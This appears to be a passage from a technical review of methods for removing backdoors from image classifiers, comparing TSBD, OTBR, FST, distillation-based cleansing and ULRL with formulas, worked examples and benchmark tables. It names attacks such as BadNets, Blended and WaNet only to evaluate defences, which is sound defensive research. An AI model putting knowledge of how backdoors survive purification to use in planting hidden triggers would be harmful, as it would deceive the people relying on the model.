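TSBD is based on two observations, the first of which compares clean unlearning with poison unlearning. Lin and colleagues had planted the backdoors themselves, so they had the triggers and could run both procedures on the same network. They stopped clean unlearning when clean accuracy had fallen to 10%, and poison unlearning when the ASR had. For each neuron $k$ they then added up how far its weights had moved, a quantity they call the neuron weight change:

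$$\text{NWC}_k = \sum_i \bigl|\theta^{\text{ul}}_{k,i} - \theta^{\text{bd}}_{k,i}\bigr|,$$

where $\theta^{\text{bd}}_{k,i}$ is the neuron's $i$-th weight in the backdoored network and $\theta^{\text{ul}}_{k,i}$ is the same weight after unlearning. The neurons that changed most in one procedure also tended to change most in the other. A defender can only run clean unlearning, but if the correlation holds, it should still point to the backdoor's neurons.

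Lin and colleagues call the correlation strong, but they show it only in plots, without a correlation coefficient. The plots cover four attacks (BadNets, Input-Aware, ISSBA and WaNet) and only the last convolutional layer of one architecture. Some correlation would probably also appear in a network without a backdoor, because neurons that strongly influence the output tend to have large gradients whatever the network is unlearning.

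A better test compares the ranking by weight change with the trigger-activated change, which can't be measured without the trigger. Lin and colleagues found that, whatever share of the neurons they selected, ranking by weight change identified more of the neurons with the largest trigger-activated change than the rankings from Fine-Pruning, CLP, ANP or RNP did. When they replaced average activation with weight change in Fine-Pruning, the ASR fell for most of the eight attacks they tried.

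To explain the correlation, Lin and colleagues looked at how strongly neurons respond to triggered images. These responses fall during poison unlearning and rise during clean unlearning, while responses to clean images barely change in either. The same neurons therefore change in opposite directions under the two kinds of unlearning, but the neuron weight change doesn't show this because it adds absolute values. They suggest that neurons with a strong response to the trigger are the easiest to modify, and that amplifying them drowns out the signals used to classify clean images. This fits the earlier finding that a network unlearned by RNP assigns clean images to the target class, and suggests that clean unlearning ruins a backdoored network partly by strengthening the backdoor.

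The second observation concerns what Lin and colleagues call activeness, the average size of a neuron's gradient during one pass of clean unlearning. In symbols, over $T$ steps,

$$A_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl\|\nabla_{\theta_k} L_t\bigr\|.$$

Neurons in the backdoored networks were more active than those in a clean network. Their activations were also larger, with a maximum of 1.71 in the last convolutional layer, against 0.57 in the clean network. Lin and colleagues conclude that a defender should keep gradients small while repairing the network. This doesn't really follow, because a difference between two finished networks is little evidence of how to turn one into the other. The better argument for the gradient penalty is that it worked in their tests.

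### The algorithm, with a small example

The defender needs a small set of clean images, by default 5% of the size of the training set.

1. Unlearn. The defender runs clean unlearning until accuracy is 10% or lower.
2. Rank. They compute the neuron weight change of every neuron and select the top $n$%, by default 15%.
3. Zero. They discard the unlearned weights and return to the original network. There they pool all the weights of the selected neurons and set to zero the $m$% that changed most, by default 70%.
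4. Fine-tune. They train the network on the clean images for 20 passes, with a penalty on the size of the gradient:

$$L_{\text{ft}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\|_2.$$

Lin and colleagues call the last step activeness-aware fine-tuning. Computing the gradient of the penalty exactly would require second derivatives, so they borrow an approximation:

$$\nabla L_{\text{ft}}(\theta) \approx (1-\alpha)\,\nabla L(\theta) + \alpha\,\nabla L\!\left(\theta + r\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|_2}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda}{r}.$$

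At each update the defender computes the ordinary gradient, takes a trial step of length $r$ in the direction that raises the loss, and computes the gradient again at that point. The actual update mixes the two gradients, and with the default settings ($r = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.7$) the second gets 70% of the weight.

Suppose a network has four neurons with four weights each, and the defender sets both $n$ and $m$ to 50%. The numbers below are invented.

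| Neuron | Original weights | How far each weight moved | NWC | Weights after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, −0.2, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.2 | unchanged |
| B | 0.9, 0.4, −0.3, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.6, 0.5 | 2.0 | 0, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| C | 0.3, 0.7, 0.6, −0.5 | 0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 | unchanged |
| D | −0.4, 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.4, 0, 0.2, 0.8 |

B and D have the highest neuron weight changes, so the defender pools their eight weights and zeroes the four that changed most. Three of these belong to B, which loses most of its function, and one belongs to D, which keeps its other three weights.

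### Why zero only part of a neuron?

Some neurons serve both the backdoor and the clean task, like the "hybrid" filters that Li, Jiang and Yi found, so pruning B and D whole could also damage the clean task. Lin and colleagues therefore assume that, within a selected neuron, the weights that changed most belong to the backdoor and the others are worth keeping.

They tested this by comparing three rules: zeroing selected neurons completely, zeroing the 70% of weights that moved most in each selected neuron, and zeroing the 70% that moved most across all selected neurons together, as TSBD does. They applied each rule to more and more neurons until the ASR first fell to 0.05% or less, then measured clean accuracy before any fine-tuning.

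| Attack | Whole neurons | 70% of each neuron | 70% of the pool (TSBD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 69.5 | 68.2 | 80.9 |
| Blended | 76.1 | 64.2 | 82.7 |
| LF | 76.4 | 78.6 | 82.4 |
| ISSBA | 74.6 | 75.4 | 83.1 |

The LF attack uses a smooth, low-frequency pattern as its trigger. Pooling kept accuracy about 8 points higher on average than zeroing whole neurons did. Sparing a fixed share of each neuron's weights did not help consistently and was much worse for Blended. Lin and colleagues suspect that this rule leaves too much of the strongest backdoor neurons intact, so the defender has to zero more neurons to compensate. In the example above, the rule would have spared the weight in B that moved by 0.5 and zeroed one in D that moved by only 0.2.

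Even with pooling, zeroing lowers accuracy by about 10 points, which fine-tuning then has to recover. On these four attacks, ordinary fine-tuning after zeroing brought accuracy back to 91.2% but let the average ASR rise from zero to 5.3%. With the gradient penalty, accuracy was 91.3% and the ASR 2.1%. Zeroing lowers the ASR much more than the penalty does, since ordinary fine-tuning without zeroing left an average ASR of 63% on the same attacks.

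Choosing $n$ seems to need less care than choosing a pruning threshold, because fine-tuning can repair the damage if a defender zeroes too many weights. Lin and colleagues tried values of $n$ from 1 to 90% on eight attacks and found that the ASR stayed low and accuracy held up over a wide range. But Xu and colleagues found that the released code tries 11 values without choosing one, and that the largest, 90%, destroyed their network.

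The learning rate for fine-tuning matters more. At the default of 0.01, the ASR averaged 2.2% over eight attacks. At 0.0001 it averaged 15.4%, and for LF it was 37%, although zeroing weights alone had reduced LF's ASR to 0%. Fine-tuning on clean images at a low learning rate can evidently restore part of a backdoor. At 0.1 the network relearned too little, and accuracy fell to 79.4%.

### TSBD against eight other defences

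The main comparison uses BackdoorBench's default settings, with 10% of the training data poisoned and a PreAct-ResNet18 (a variant of ResNet-18) as the model. It covers eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and seven each on Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB, where SIG cannot reach a 10% poisoning ratio. The defences had clean images equal to 5% of the training set, except CLP, which uses none, and RNP, which had 0.5% because it did poorly with more. The figures are average percentages.

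| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | Tiny ImageNet accuracy | Tiny ImageNet ASR | GTSRB accuracy | GTSRB ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 97.3 | 56.2 | 99.2 | 97.9 | 92.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.1 | 34.8 | 55.6 | 40.9 | 98.4 | 44.9 |
| Fine-Pruning | 91.8 | 54.7 | 52.1 | 65.1 | 98.0 | 65.9 |
| NAD | 91.8 | 33.0 | 46.8 | 29.5 | 98.4 | 41.9 |
| Neural Cleanse | 90.7 | 27.2 | 52.5 | 33.3 | 96.5 | 1.5 |
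| ANP | 91.0 | 36.5 | 52.9 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 40.0 |
| CLP | 89.3 | 78.0 | 56.0 | 86.0 | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| I-BAU | 87.9 | 17.4 | 52.1 | 86.2 | 95.8 | 15.0 |
| RNP | 89.0 | 29.3 | 32.2 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 57.0 |
| TSBD | 91.7 | 2.2 | 53.8 | 1.0 | 97.4 | 0.9 |

TSBD's advantage is that it never failed badly. The next table gives each attack's remaining ASR on CIFAR-10 under six of the defences. The Trojan attack optimises its trigger against an already trained network.

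| Attack | Fine-tuning | Neural Cleanse | ANP | I-BAU | RNP | TSBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.5 | 1.3 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 25.0 | 1.3 |
| Blended | 96.1 | 99.9 | 84.9 | 50.5 | 79.7 | 2.6 |
| Input-Aware | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 27.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| LF | 78.4 | 1.4 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| SIG | 2.4 | 98.3 | 36.4 | 3.7 | 98.3 | 1.3 |
| ISSBA | 74.8 | 0.6 | 60.2 | 4.0 | 17.9 | 1.7 |
| Trojan | 6.0 | 8.2 | 46.3 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
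| WaNet | 17.1 | 7.5 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

TSBD left the lowest ASR of the nine defences on only three of the eight attacks (Blended, SIG and WaNet). Neural Cleanse did better on LF and ISSBA, and I-BAU did better on Trojan. But every other defence left an ASR above 50% on at least one attack, while TSBD's highest was 5.1%. Neural Cleanse's high average ASR comes from Blended and SIG, where it changed neither ASR nor accuracy. On the other six attacks, its ASR averaged 3.3%, compared with 2.2% for TSBD.

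Average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was slightly higher after TSBD than before it, which Lin and colleagues present as removing the backdoor with the least loss of accuracy. Accuracy rose for Input-Aware, SIG and WaNet but fell by an average of 1.5 points for the other five attacks. The gains may also have little to do with removing a backdoor, since TSBD raised accuracy when Xu and colleagues ran it on a matching model that had never been poisoned.

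On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell by 2.4 points on average. Plain fine-tuning beat TSBD on both accuracy and ASR for BadNets and WaNet. RNP disabled almost all the backdoors but reduced accuracy by 24 points. On VGG19-BN, a deeper variant of VGG-16, ANP reduced the average ASR on CIFAR-10 to 0.9%, compared with 5.1% for TSBD. TSBD's worst result was 13.3%, on Input-Aware. ANP lost more accuracy, however, averaging 86.1% against TSBD's 89.8%.

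TSBD also worked on a vision transformer, though Lin and colleagues tested only two attacks on it. It cut Input-Aware's ASR from 92.3% to 4.4%, with a 5.5-point drop in accuracy, and WaNet's from 81.0% to 1.6%, with a drop of less than a point. ANP left Input-Aware's ASR at 50.7% and had no effect on WaNet's.

A smaller clean set mainly reduces accuracy. When the set was cut from 2,500 CIFAR-10 images to 500, the average ASR was 2.9% and accuracy was 89.6%. With 250 images, the ASR was the same but accuracy fell to 86.4%. A low poisoning ratio is more of a concern. TSBD removed the backdoors well when the attacker had poisoned 5 or 10% of the data, but less well at 1%. Lin and colleagues suspect that the backdoor's neurons stand out less during unlearning when the ratio is low. RNP and ANP also had trouble with small amounts of poison.

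TSBD is fairly quick. A full run on CIFAR-10, including loading and testing, took 159 seconds, compared with 123 for RNP, 505 for ANP and 733 for Neural Cleanse.

### Do the results hold outside BackdoorBench?

Iwahana and colleagues tested TSBD as a baseline for their own defence and got much worse results. They used a ResNet-18, trained their own backdoored networks, and gave the defender the usual 5% of clean data. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, TSBD left an average ASR of 47.4%. It nearly removed Trojan (3.6%), Blended (3.7%) and Input-Aware (8.4%), but left WaNet at 83.6% and LIRA at 93.8%. For BadNets, usually the easiest attack to defend against, the ASR was 91.4% and clean accuracy was only 29.2%. On GTSRB, the average ASR was 75.0%.

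An accuracy of 29% after fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images suggests that something went wrong in the procedure beyond a poor choice of neurons. The default settings may not suit networks trained in another way, and researchers have little incentive to tune a rival method. However, when Xu and colleagues ran TSBD's released code in BackdoorBench, it removed WaNet's backdoor from all nine networks in which the attack had worked. TSBD's published results therefore seem reproducible under BackdoorBench's conditions, but there is little reason to expect the same settings to work elsewhere.

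RNP also did worse when other researchers tested it. Its average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 5.0% in its own paper, 29.3% in Lin and colleagues' comparison, and 62.7% in Iwahana and colleagues' comparison. The three papers used different attacks and architectures, but the pattern is still discouraging for anyone choosing a defence from published averages.

### OTBR: unlearning on random noise

TSBD needs clean images for both unlearning and fine-tuning. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Optimal Transport-based Backdoor Repairing (OTBR), which needs no clean images. OTBR unlearns on random noise, prunes, and then mixes the pruned network with the original.

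The noise images have random pixels and random labels, and the defender takes 20 steps of gradient ascent on them. The neurons that change most are again roughly those that change most under poison unlearning. The evidence is again a plot of the last convolutional layer, this time only for BadNets and Blended.

The extended version of *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* tracks unlearning on noise and on clean images step by step. In the first few steps, unlearning on noise lowered both clean accuracy and the ASR, while unlearning on clean images lowered only clean accuracy. Later, both led to the same state of low accuracy and high ASR, so enough unlearning on noise seems to expose the backdoor much as unlearning on clean images does.

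Next, the defender prunes the 5% of neurons with the highest neuron weight change. Over four attacks on CIFAR-10, this removed the backdoor, lowering the ASR to 1.8% on average, but it also lowered accuracy to 62.2%. The defender has no data to repair this damage by fine-tuning. Simply averaging the weights of the pruned and original networks restored accuracy to 91.0% but raised the ASR to 49.7%.

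OTBR therefore rearranges the pruned network before averaging. Optimal transport is a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to move mass from one distribution to another. In each layer, every neuron $i$ of the pruned network supplies the same mass, $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of neurons. Every neuron $j$ of the original network demands a mass $\beta_j$ proportional to its neuron weight change. The cost $C_{ij}$ of moving mass from $i$ to $j$ is the distance between their weights, and the plan $T$ solves

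$$\min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j T_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}, \quad \sum_i T_{ij} = \beta_j.$$

Position $j$ then receives a blend of the pruned network's neurons, $\tilde\theta_j = \frac{1}{\beta_j}\sum_i T_{ij}\,\theta_i$, after an adjustment for the blending in the previous layer. The final weights are $\lambda\tilde\theta + (1-\lambda)\theta^{\text{bd}}$, with $\lambda = 0.5$ by default.

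Unequal demand targets the backdoor. Suppose a layer has three neurons that account for 60%, 20% and 20% of the weight change, and the defender has pruned the first. Each neuron supplies a third of the mass, but the positions demand mass in proportion to those shares. If every neuron first fills its own position, the second and third have mass left over, which has to go to the first position. That position ends up as 56% its own pruned neuron and 44% a mixture of the other two, while the second and third keep their own weights. Averaging with the original network then halves the backdoor neuron's old weights and adds part of its neighbours' weights.

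On the same four attacks, this fusion gave an average ASR of 5.5% and an accuracy of 88.8%. When the researchers replaced the demands with equal or random ones, the results were no longer consistently good.

#### Comparison with defences that have data

The group tested OTBR on 16 combinations of attack and dataset and compared it with CLP and five defences that had 5% of clean data (0.5% for RNP). They counted a defence as successful if it brought the ASR below 20% and reduced accuracy by less than 10 points. The last column applies stricter limits to their figures, requiring an ASR below 10% and an accuracy loss of less than 5 points.

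| Defence | Clean data? | Average loss of accuracy (points) | Successes out of 16 | Successes under stricter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Yes | 1.5 | 8 | 5 |
| NAD | Yes | 2.6 | 9 | 5 |
| ANP | Yes | 2.6 | 10 | 7 |
| I-BAU | Yes | 3.9 | 5 | 3 |
| RNP | Yes | 12.2 | 7 | 4 |
| CLP | No | 3.7 | 2 | 2 |
| OTBR | No | 3.0 | 16 | 11 |

OTBR ranks first under either standard, but its score is perfect only under the more lenient one. On CIFAR-10, it left WaNet with an attack success rate of 10.9%, and removing ISSBA lowered accuracy by 7.6 points.

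The table omits TSBD, but the TSBD and OTBR papers report identical figures for the undefended networks, so their results are comparable. Over the seven CIFAR-10 attacks they share, TSBD left an average ASR of 2.3% and an accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 5.8% and 88.6% for OTBR. Over the five shared attacks on Tiny ImageNet, TSBD left an ASR of 0.6% and an accuracy of 54.1%, compared with 0.8% and 53.8% for OTBR. The clean data that TSBD uses therefore adds about three points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and hardly any on Tiny ImageNet.

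CLP can probably do more without data than its two successes show. Lin and colleagues suggested in 2024 that CLP depends on a particular arrangement of convolutional and normalisation layers. On an ordinary ResNet-18, it matched or outperformed OTBR. Against BadNets, it left an ASR of 9.0% and lost 0.2 points of accuracy, while OTBR left 8.1% and lost 7.1 points.

One of OTBR's apparent successes on another architecture may be due to a misprint. For LF on VGG19-BN, the group reports an ASR of 93.83% before defence and 18.37% after OTBR. The TSBD paper gives a pre-defence ASR of 13.83% for what seems to be the same network, since the CLP results are identical. If the lower figure is right, OTBR slightly increased the ASR.

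A defender without data cannot even measure clean accuracy, so they must choose OTBR's settings in advance. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, pruning 5 to 25% of neurons worked, as did values of $\lambda$ from 0.4 to 0.8, but the paper does not report these ranges for the attacks that were harder for OTBR to remove.

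## Reinitialising the classifier layer

TSBD zeroes weights inside the network, then fine-tunes to replace them. Other defences reset weights to random values, and two of them focus on the last layer, the classifier. The earlier layers, called the feature extractor, turn an image into a list of numbers, its features. The classifier has one neuron per class, which computes a weighted sum of the features as the score for that class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 512 features and ten output neurons, so its classifier holds 5,130 of about 11 million parameters. A backdoor with a single target class has to raise that class's score, so the output neuron for that class is an obvious place to intervene.

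### FST: moving the features as well as the classifier

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, first checked whether a new classifier is enough to remove a backdoor. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks with BadNets, Blended, ISSBA and LC (a clean-label attack that distorts images of the target class so that the network relies on the trigger), poisoning only 0.5 or 1% of the data. They then fine-tuned different parts of each network on clean images. The figures are average percentages.

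| What the defender trains | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.68 | 89.94 |
| Classifier only | 94.35 | 90.91 |
| Whole network | 92.61 | 74.36 |
| Whole network, after reinitialising the classifier | 93.64 | 52.60 |
| Feature extractor only, with a random classifier that stays fixed | 91.81 | 15.11 |

Retraining the classifier did work when the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the data, bringing the ASR below 5%. Min, Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to the features. In their plots for Blended, triggered images form a separate cluster at 10% poison, but at 1% they mix with clean images of the target class. A new classifier trained on clean images then assigns this whole region to the target class, and the trigger works again. The defender therefore has to shift the features too in order to remove the backdoor.

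Feature Shift Tuning (FST) does this by reinitialising the classifier and penalising any return to its old weights:

$$\min_{\theta,\, w} \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(f(w;\, \phi(\theta; x)),\, y)\bigr] + \alpha\,\langle w, w^{\text{ori}}\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|w\|_2 = \|w^{\text{ori}}\|_2.$$

Here $\phi(\theta; x)$ denotes the features of image $x$, $w$ the classifier's weights and $w^{\text{ori}}$ their backdoored values. The inner product $\langle w, w^{\text{ori}}\rangle$ is large when the two vectors point the same way. As the classifier turns away from its old direction, the feature extractor has to change to keep clean images correctly classified. Without the constraint on the length of $w$, the defender could lower the penalty indefinitely by making the weights larger, so FST rescales them after every step.

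With 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set as clean data, FST reduced the average ASR to 0.52% over 19 combinations of attack and poisoning ratio, while accuracy fell by one point to 93.07%. The average ASR was 7.9% after ANP, nearly two-thirds of it from a single failure on LC, and 22.1% after a simplified form of sharpness-aware fine-tuning. The paper reports an average of 54.5% for I-BAU, but the individual I-BAU results average only 21.3%, so FST's lead over I-BAU is smaller than reported. FST also reduced the ASR of Adap-Blend, an attack designed to mix triggered and clean features, from 83.0% to 1.4%. With only fifty clean images, FST kept the overall ASR below 2%.

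The results depend on the architecture. VGG19-BN ends with several linear layers, and FST failed when Min, Qin and colleagues applied it only to the last one. Extending the penalty to all of them reduced the average ASR to 6.2%. On a large pre-trained transformer, reinitialising the classifier and fine-tuning without the penalty was almost enough, leaving an ASR of 1.9% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.2% for FST. Both methods lowered accuracy there by about five points, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation for large models.

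### Resetting every layer, without labels

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, reset weights throughout the network and then repair the damage by knowledge distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to copy another's outputs (the teacher's). The backdoored network is the teacher. The student starts as a copy of it with some weights replaced by random ones: 1% in the first layers, rising to 27% in the last two blocks, and 10% in the classifier. The defender then minimises

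$$\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p^{t}(x_i)\,\|\,p^{s}(x_i)\bigr),$$

where $p^t$ and $p^s$ are the class probabilities that teacher and student assign to image $x_i$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. The teacher supplies the answers, so the images need no labels. Since clean images do not contain the trigger, the teacher's answers on them mostly leave the backdoor out.

With 2,500 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, this method lowered the average ASR of six attacks from 97.2% to 3.7% and accuracy from 92.7% to 91.6%. Each figure is an average over 14 networks per attack, far more than most papers in this field train. ANP lowered ASR further, to 1.6%, but it also lowered accuracy further, to 90.1%, and used labels.

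The images do not even have to show the right kinds of object, though the defence becomes less reliable if they don't.

| Unlabelled images used to repair CIFAR-10 networks | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 from CIFAR-10 | 3.7 | 91.6 |
| 2,500 traffic signs from GTSRB | 18.0 | 82.6 |
| 2,500 from Tiny ImageNet | 15.3 | 91.1 |
| 20,000 from 1,000 ImageNet classes | 9.7 | 92.0 |

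Some individual results were worse than the averages suggest. WaNet still had an ASR of 84% with traffic signs, and Blended had 62% with the Tiny ImageNet images. Distillation also offers little protection against backdoors that use patterns already found in clean images. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built such backdoors, which passed to the student almost intact.

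Pang and colleagues argue for resetting more of the later layers because, in their plots for BadNets, resetting an early layer scrambled the clean classes without breaking the trigger's link to the target class, while resetting a late layer kept the clean classes together and partly broke the link. The measured benefit is small, however. Resetting the same share of every layer gave practically the same result as resetting more of the later layers, with an ASR of 3.9% and an accuracy of 91.4%. Only resetting mostly early layers was clearly worse. It reduced accuracy to 86.3%, although its ASR of 2.1% was the lowest of the three.

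### ULRL: finding which output neurons to reset

FST reinitialises the whole classifier, so the network has to relearn every class from a small clean set. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2024; revised June 2025) uses clean unlearning to avoid this. Its method, ULRL ("unlearn and relearn"), resets at most two output neurons.

1. Unlearn. The defender runs clean unlearning on the whole network until accuracy falls below a floor, set at 20% in the experiments.
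2. Flag. They compare the classifier's weights before and after unlearning, and look for output neurons whose weights changed unusually far. The pseudocode scores neuron $i$ by a median absolute deviation (MAD),

$$\text{MAD}_i = \text{median}\bigl(\,|\Delta w_i - \text{median}(\Delta w)|\,\bigr),$$

where $\Delta w_i$ is the absolute changes in that neuron's weights and $\Delta w$ is the changes across the layer. A neuron is suspicious if its score exceeds a threshold $\tau$ of 3.5. If more than two neurons pass, the defender keeps the two strongest outliers.

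3. Reset. The defender returns to the original network and gives the flagged neurons new random weights by He initialisation, a standard rule that sets the scale according to the number of inputs. With 512 inputs, the weights fall between $-\sqrt{2/512}$ and $\sqrt{2/512}$, or ±0.0625. The biases become zero.
4. Relearn. They train the whole network on the clean images for 20 passes, with a penalty on the flagged set $S$:

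$$\min_{\theta,\, w} \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(f(w;\, \phi(\theta; x)),\, y)\bigr] + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \frac{w_i \cdot w_i^{\text{ori}}}{\|w_i\|_2\, \|w_i^{\text{ori}}\|_2}.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between a neuron's current and original weights. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, so the penalty pushes the weights past a right angle towards the opposite of their original direction. The cosine depends only on direction. If the original weights were (3, 4), then (−3, −4) and (−30, −40) would both have a cosine of −1, but their inner products with the original weights would be −25 and −250. ULRL therefore needs no constraint on the length of the weights.

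ULRL uses the median because a few extreme weight changes can inflate the standard deviation, which raises the threshold so far that neurons that should stand out no longer do. Replacing the cosine in ULRL with an inner product raised the ASR for Blended from 0.54% to 14.51% and lowered accuracy from 91.83% to 84.23%. The test apparently left out the length constraint that FST pairs with its inner-product penalty, so it does not show that FST's penalty is inferior.

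#### A Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10

Min, Pham and Sun work through an example with a PreAct-ResNet18. The attacker has poisoned 10% of the training images, with class 0 as the target. The network has a clean accuracy of 93.47% and an ASR of 99.92%.

After unlearning, neuron 0 scores 23.20 and neuron 6 scores 12.43, both well above the threshold of 3.5. Neuron 0 corresponds to the target class, but neuron 6 corresponds to frogs, which have no part in the attack, so it looks like a false positive. The defender resets both neurons, replacing 2 × 513 = 1,026 parameters, and starts relearning. The ASR is 28.09% after three passes and 0.49% after eight, when accuracy settles at 90.43%. (The paper's main comparison gives 0.54% and 91.83% for the same case.) Resetting neuron 6 does little harm, because the clean images include frogs from which the network can relearn it.

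#### What unlearning and the penalty each contribute

Resetting the right neurons is not enough to remove the backdoor. Without the cosine penalty, the attack success rate (ASR) after relearning was 96.5% for Blended and 86.1% for WaNet, though it fell to 22.3% for BadNets. The SIG result is hard to interpret because the table with these results lists SIG's undefended ASR as 1.4%, while the main comparison lists it as 98.3%.

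Unlearning tells the defender where to apply the penalty. Min, Pham and Sun tested this by resetting random output neurons instead.

| Output neurons reset | Blended: ASR (%) | Blended: change in accuracy (points) | WaNet: ASR (%) | WaNet: change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by unlearning | 0.5 | −1.6 | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| 1 at random | 66.3 | −1.9 | 62.9 | +0.2 |
| 2 at random | 57.8 | −1.9 | 45.6 | −7.9 |
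| 5 at random | 2.8 | −3.4 | 28.2 | −19.4 |
| All 10 | 0.0 | −3.5 | 0.1 | −32.4 |

Resetting all ten neurons also removed both backdoors, so the main benefit of unlearning is preserving accuracy. For BadNets, the choice of neurons hardly affected the ASR, which was 2.67% after resetting two random neurons and 2.70% after resetting the flagged ones, but the random choice lowered accuracy by twice as much.

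A defender could perhaps find the neuron more easily by checking which class the unlearned network predicts, instead of using the weight statistics. ULRL nearly always flagged the target class, and Li and colleagues had already found that a backdoored network assigns clean images to that class after unlearning.

### ULRL against five other defences

In the main comparison, every defence receives clean images equal to 1% of the training set. The comparison covers 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, nine on GTSRB and eight each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, all with a PreAct-ResNet18. The table shows the average ASR in percent and the average change in accuracy in percentage points for three of the datasets.

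| Defence | CIFAR-10: ASR | CIFAR-10: accuracy | GTSRB: ASR | GTSRB: accuracy | Tiny ImageNet: ASR | Tiny ImageNet: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 25.4 | +0.7 | 40.0 | +5.8 | 45.6 | −8.8 |
| I-BAU | 50.3 | −10.4 | 40.5 | −34.6 | 88.4 | −6.5 |
| ANP | 14.0 | −4.9 | 5.0 | −2.2 | 45.4 | −3.0 |
| RNP | 6.6 | −9.6 | 13.4 | −5.4 | 0.0 | −15.2 |
| FST | 11.4 | +0.8 | 7.4 | −4.4 | 3.5 | −32.7 |
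| ULRL | 1.3 | +0.7 | 2.5 | +5.2 | 0.0 | −1.7 |

ULRL's highest ASR on CIFAR-10 was 11.6%, against LC. Its gains in accuracy come mostly from Blind, an attack that tampers with the loss calculation during training and had left the GTSRB network with an accuracy of only 42.6%. Over the other eight GTSRB attacks, ULRL lowered accuracy by one percentage point on average. The comparison also includes a semantic backdoor, which makes the network classify green cars as frogs without any added pattern. ULRL reduced its ASR from 100% to 0%, but every figure for this attack is a multiple of 20%, so the test may have used very few images.

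ULRL's advantage over FST is clearest on datasets with many classes. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, 1% of the training set is only five images per class. FST has to relearn every output neuron from these images and lost 19 and 33 points of accuracy, while ULRL kept all but two neurons. FST needs more data for such tasks. Its own paper used 5% of the training set for both datasets and started from a pre-trained network.

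ULRL's results were less convincing on VGG19-BN. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR after ULRL was 10.0%, and WaNet's was 25.7%. ANP and RNP each left a lower ASR than ULRL for eight of the nine attacks. Their averages were higher only because both failed completely against Blind. Without Blind, the average ASR was 1.6% for ANP and 11.0% for ULRL, although ANP lost 3.5 points of accuracy and ULRL lost 2.0. Min, Pham and Sun also gave ANP an advantage by using the ASR to choose its pruning threshold.

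They report that a higher learning rate eliminates the remaining ASR for LC, Blended and Input-Aware on VGG19-BN, but a defender would not know that one was needed. The default settings already vary widely by dataset and architecture, from 0.001 to 0.1 for the relearning rate and from 0.001 to 1 for $\alpha$.

ULRL also cut the average ASR of six attacks on CIFAR-10 from 94.1% to 0.6% on a vision transformer, ViT-B-16, and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. The largest loss of accuracy was 5.4 points, against BadNets. The researchers tested no other defence on this network, so the result does not show whether ULRL suits transformers better than other defences do.

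With less than 0.5% of clean data, ULRL became unreliable against several attacks, including Blended, ISSBA and Input-Aware. Low poisoning ratios weaken ULRL less than they weaken RNP and TSBD. Against Blended, ULRL reduced the ASR to 2.1% at a 1% poisoning ratio, and from 56.1% to 14.5% at a 0.1% ratio. ULRL took 80 seconds to run on CIFAR-10, compared with 24 for FST and 614 for ANP.

### Is the backdoor really in a few output neurons?

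Min, Pham and Sun build this assumption into their definition of a backdoor, which requires a small set of neurons that make the network predict the target class whenever they are active. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) describes a detector that also looks for backdoors in the classifier, by feeding it artificial features.

With a single target class, the assumption is true in a weak sense, because anything that makes the network answer "class 0" has to act through neuron 0. But the network must recognise the trigger largely in the earlier layers, because Blended survived the reset of neuron 0 when the penalty was missing, and the backdoors in the FST experiments survived when the defender retrained the whole classifier. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, warns that users often replace the final layers of a downloaded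 model and keep its feature extractor, which may itself contain a backdoor.

ULRL may therefore still work against a backdoor held mostly in earlier layers. Relearning adjusts the whole network, and the penalty stops the flagged neuron from using the features as it did before. However, the earlier layers may still respond to the trigger, even if that response no longer leads to the target class. A low ASR cannot rule this out, and Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, warn that repaired networks can retain trigger-related features.

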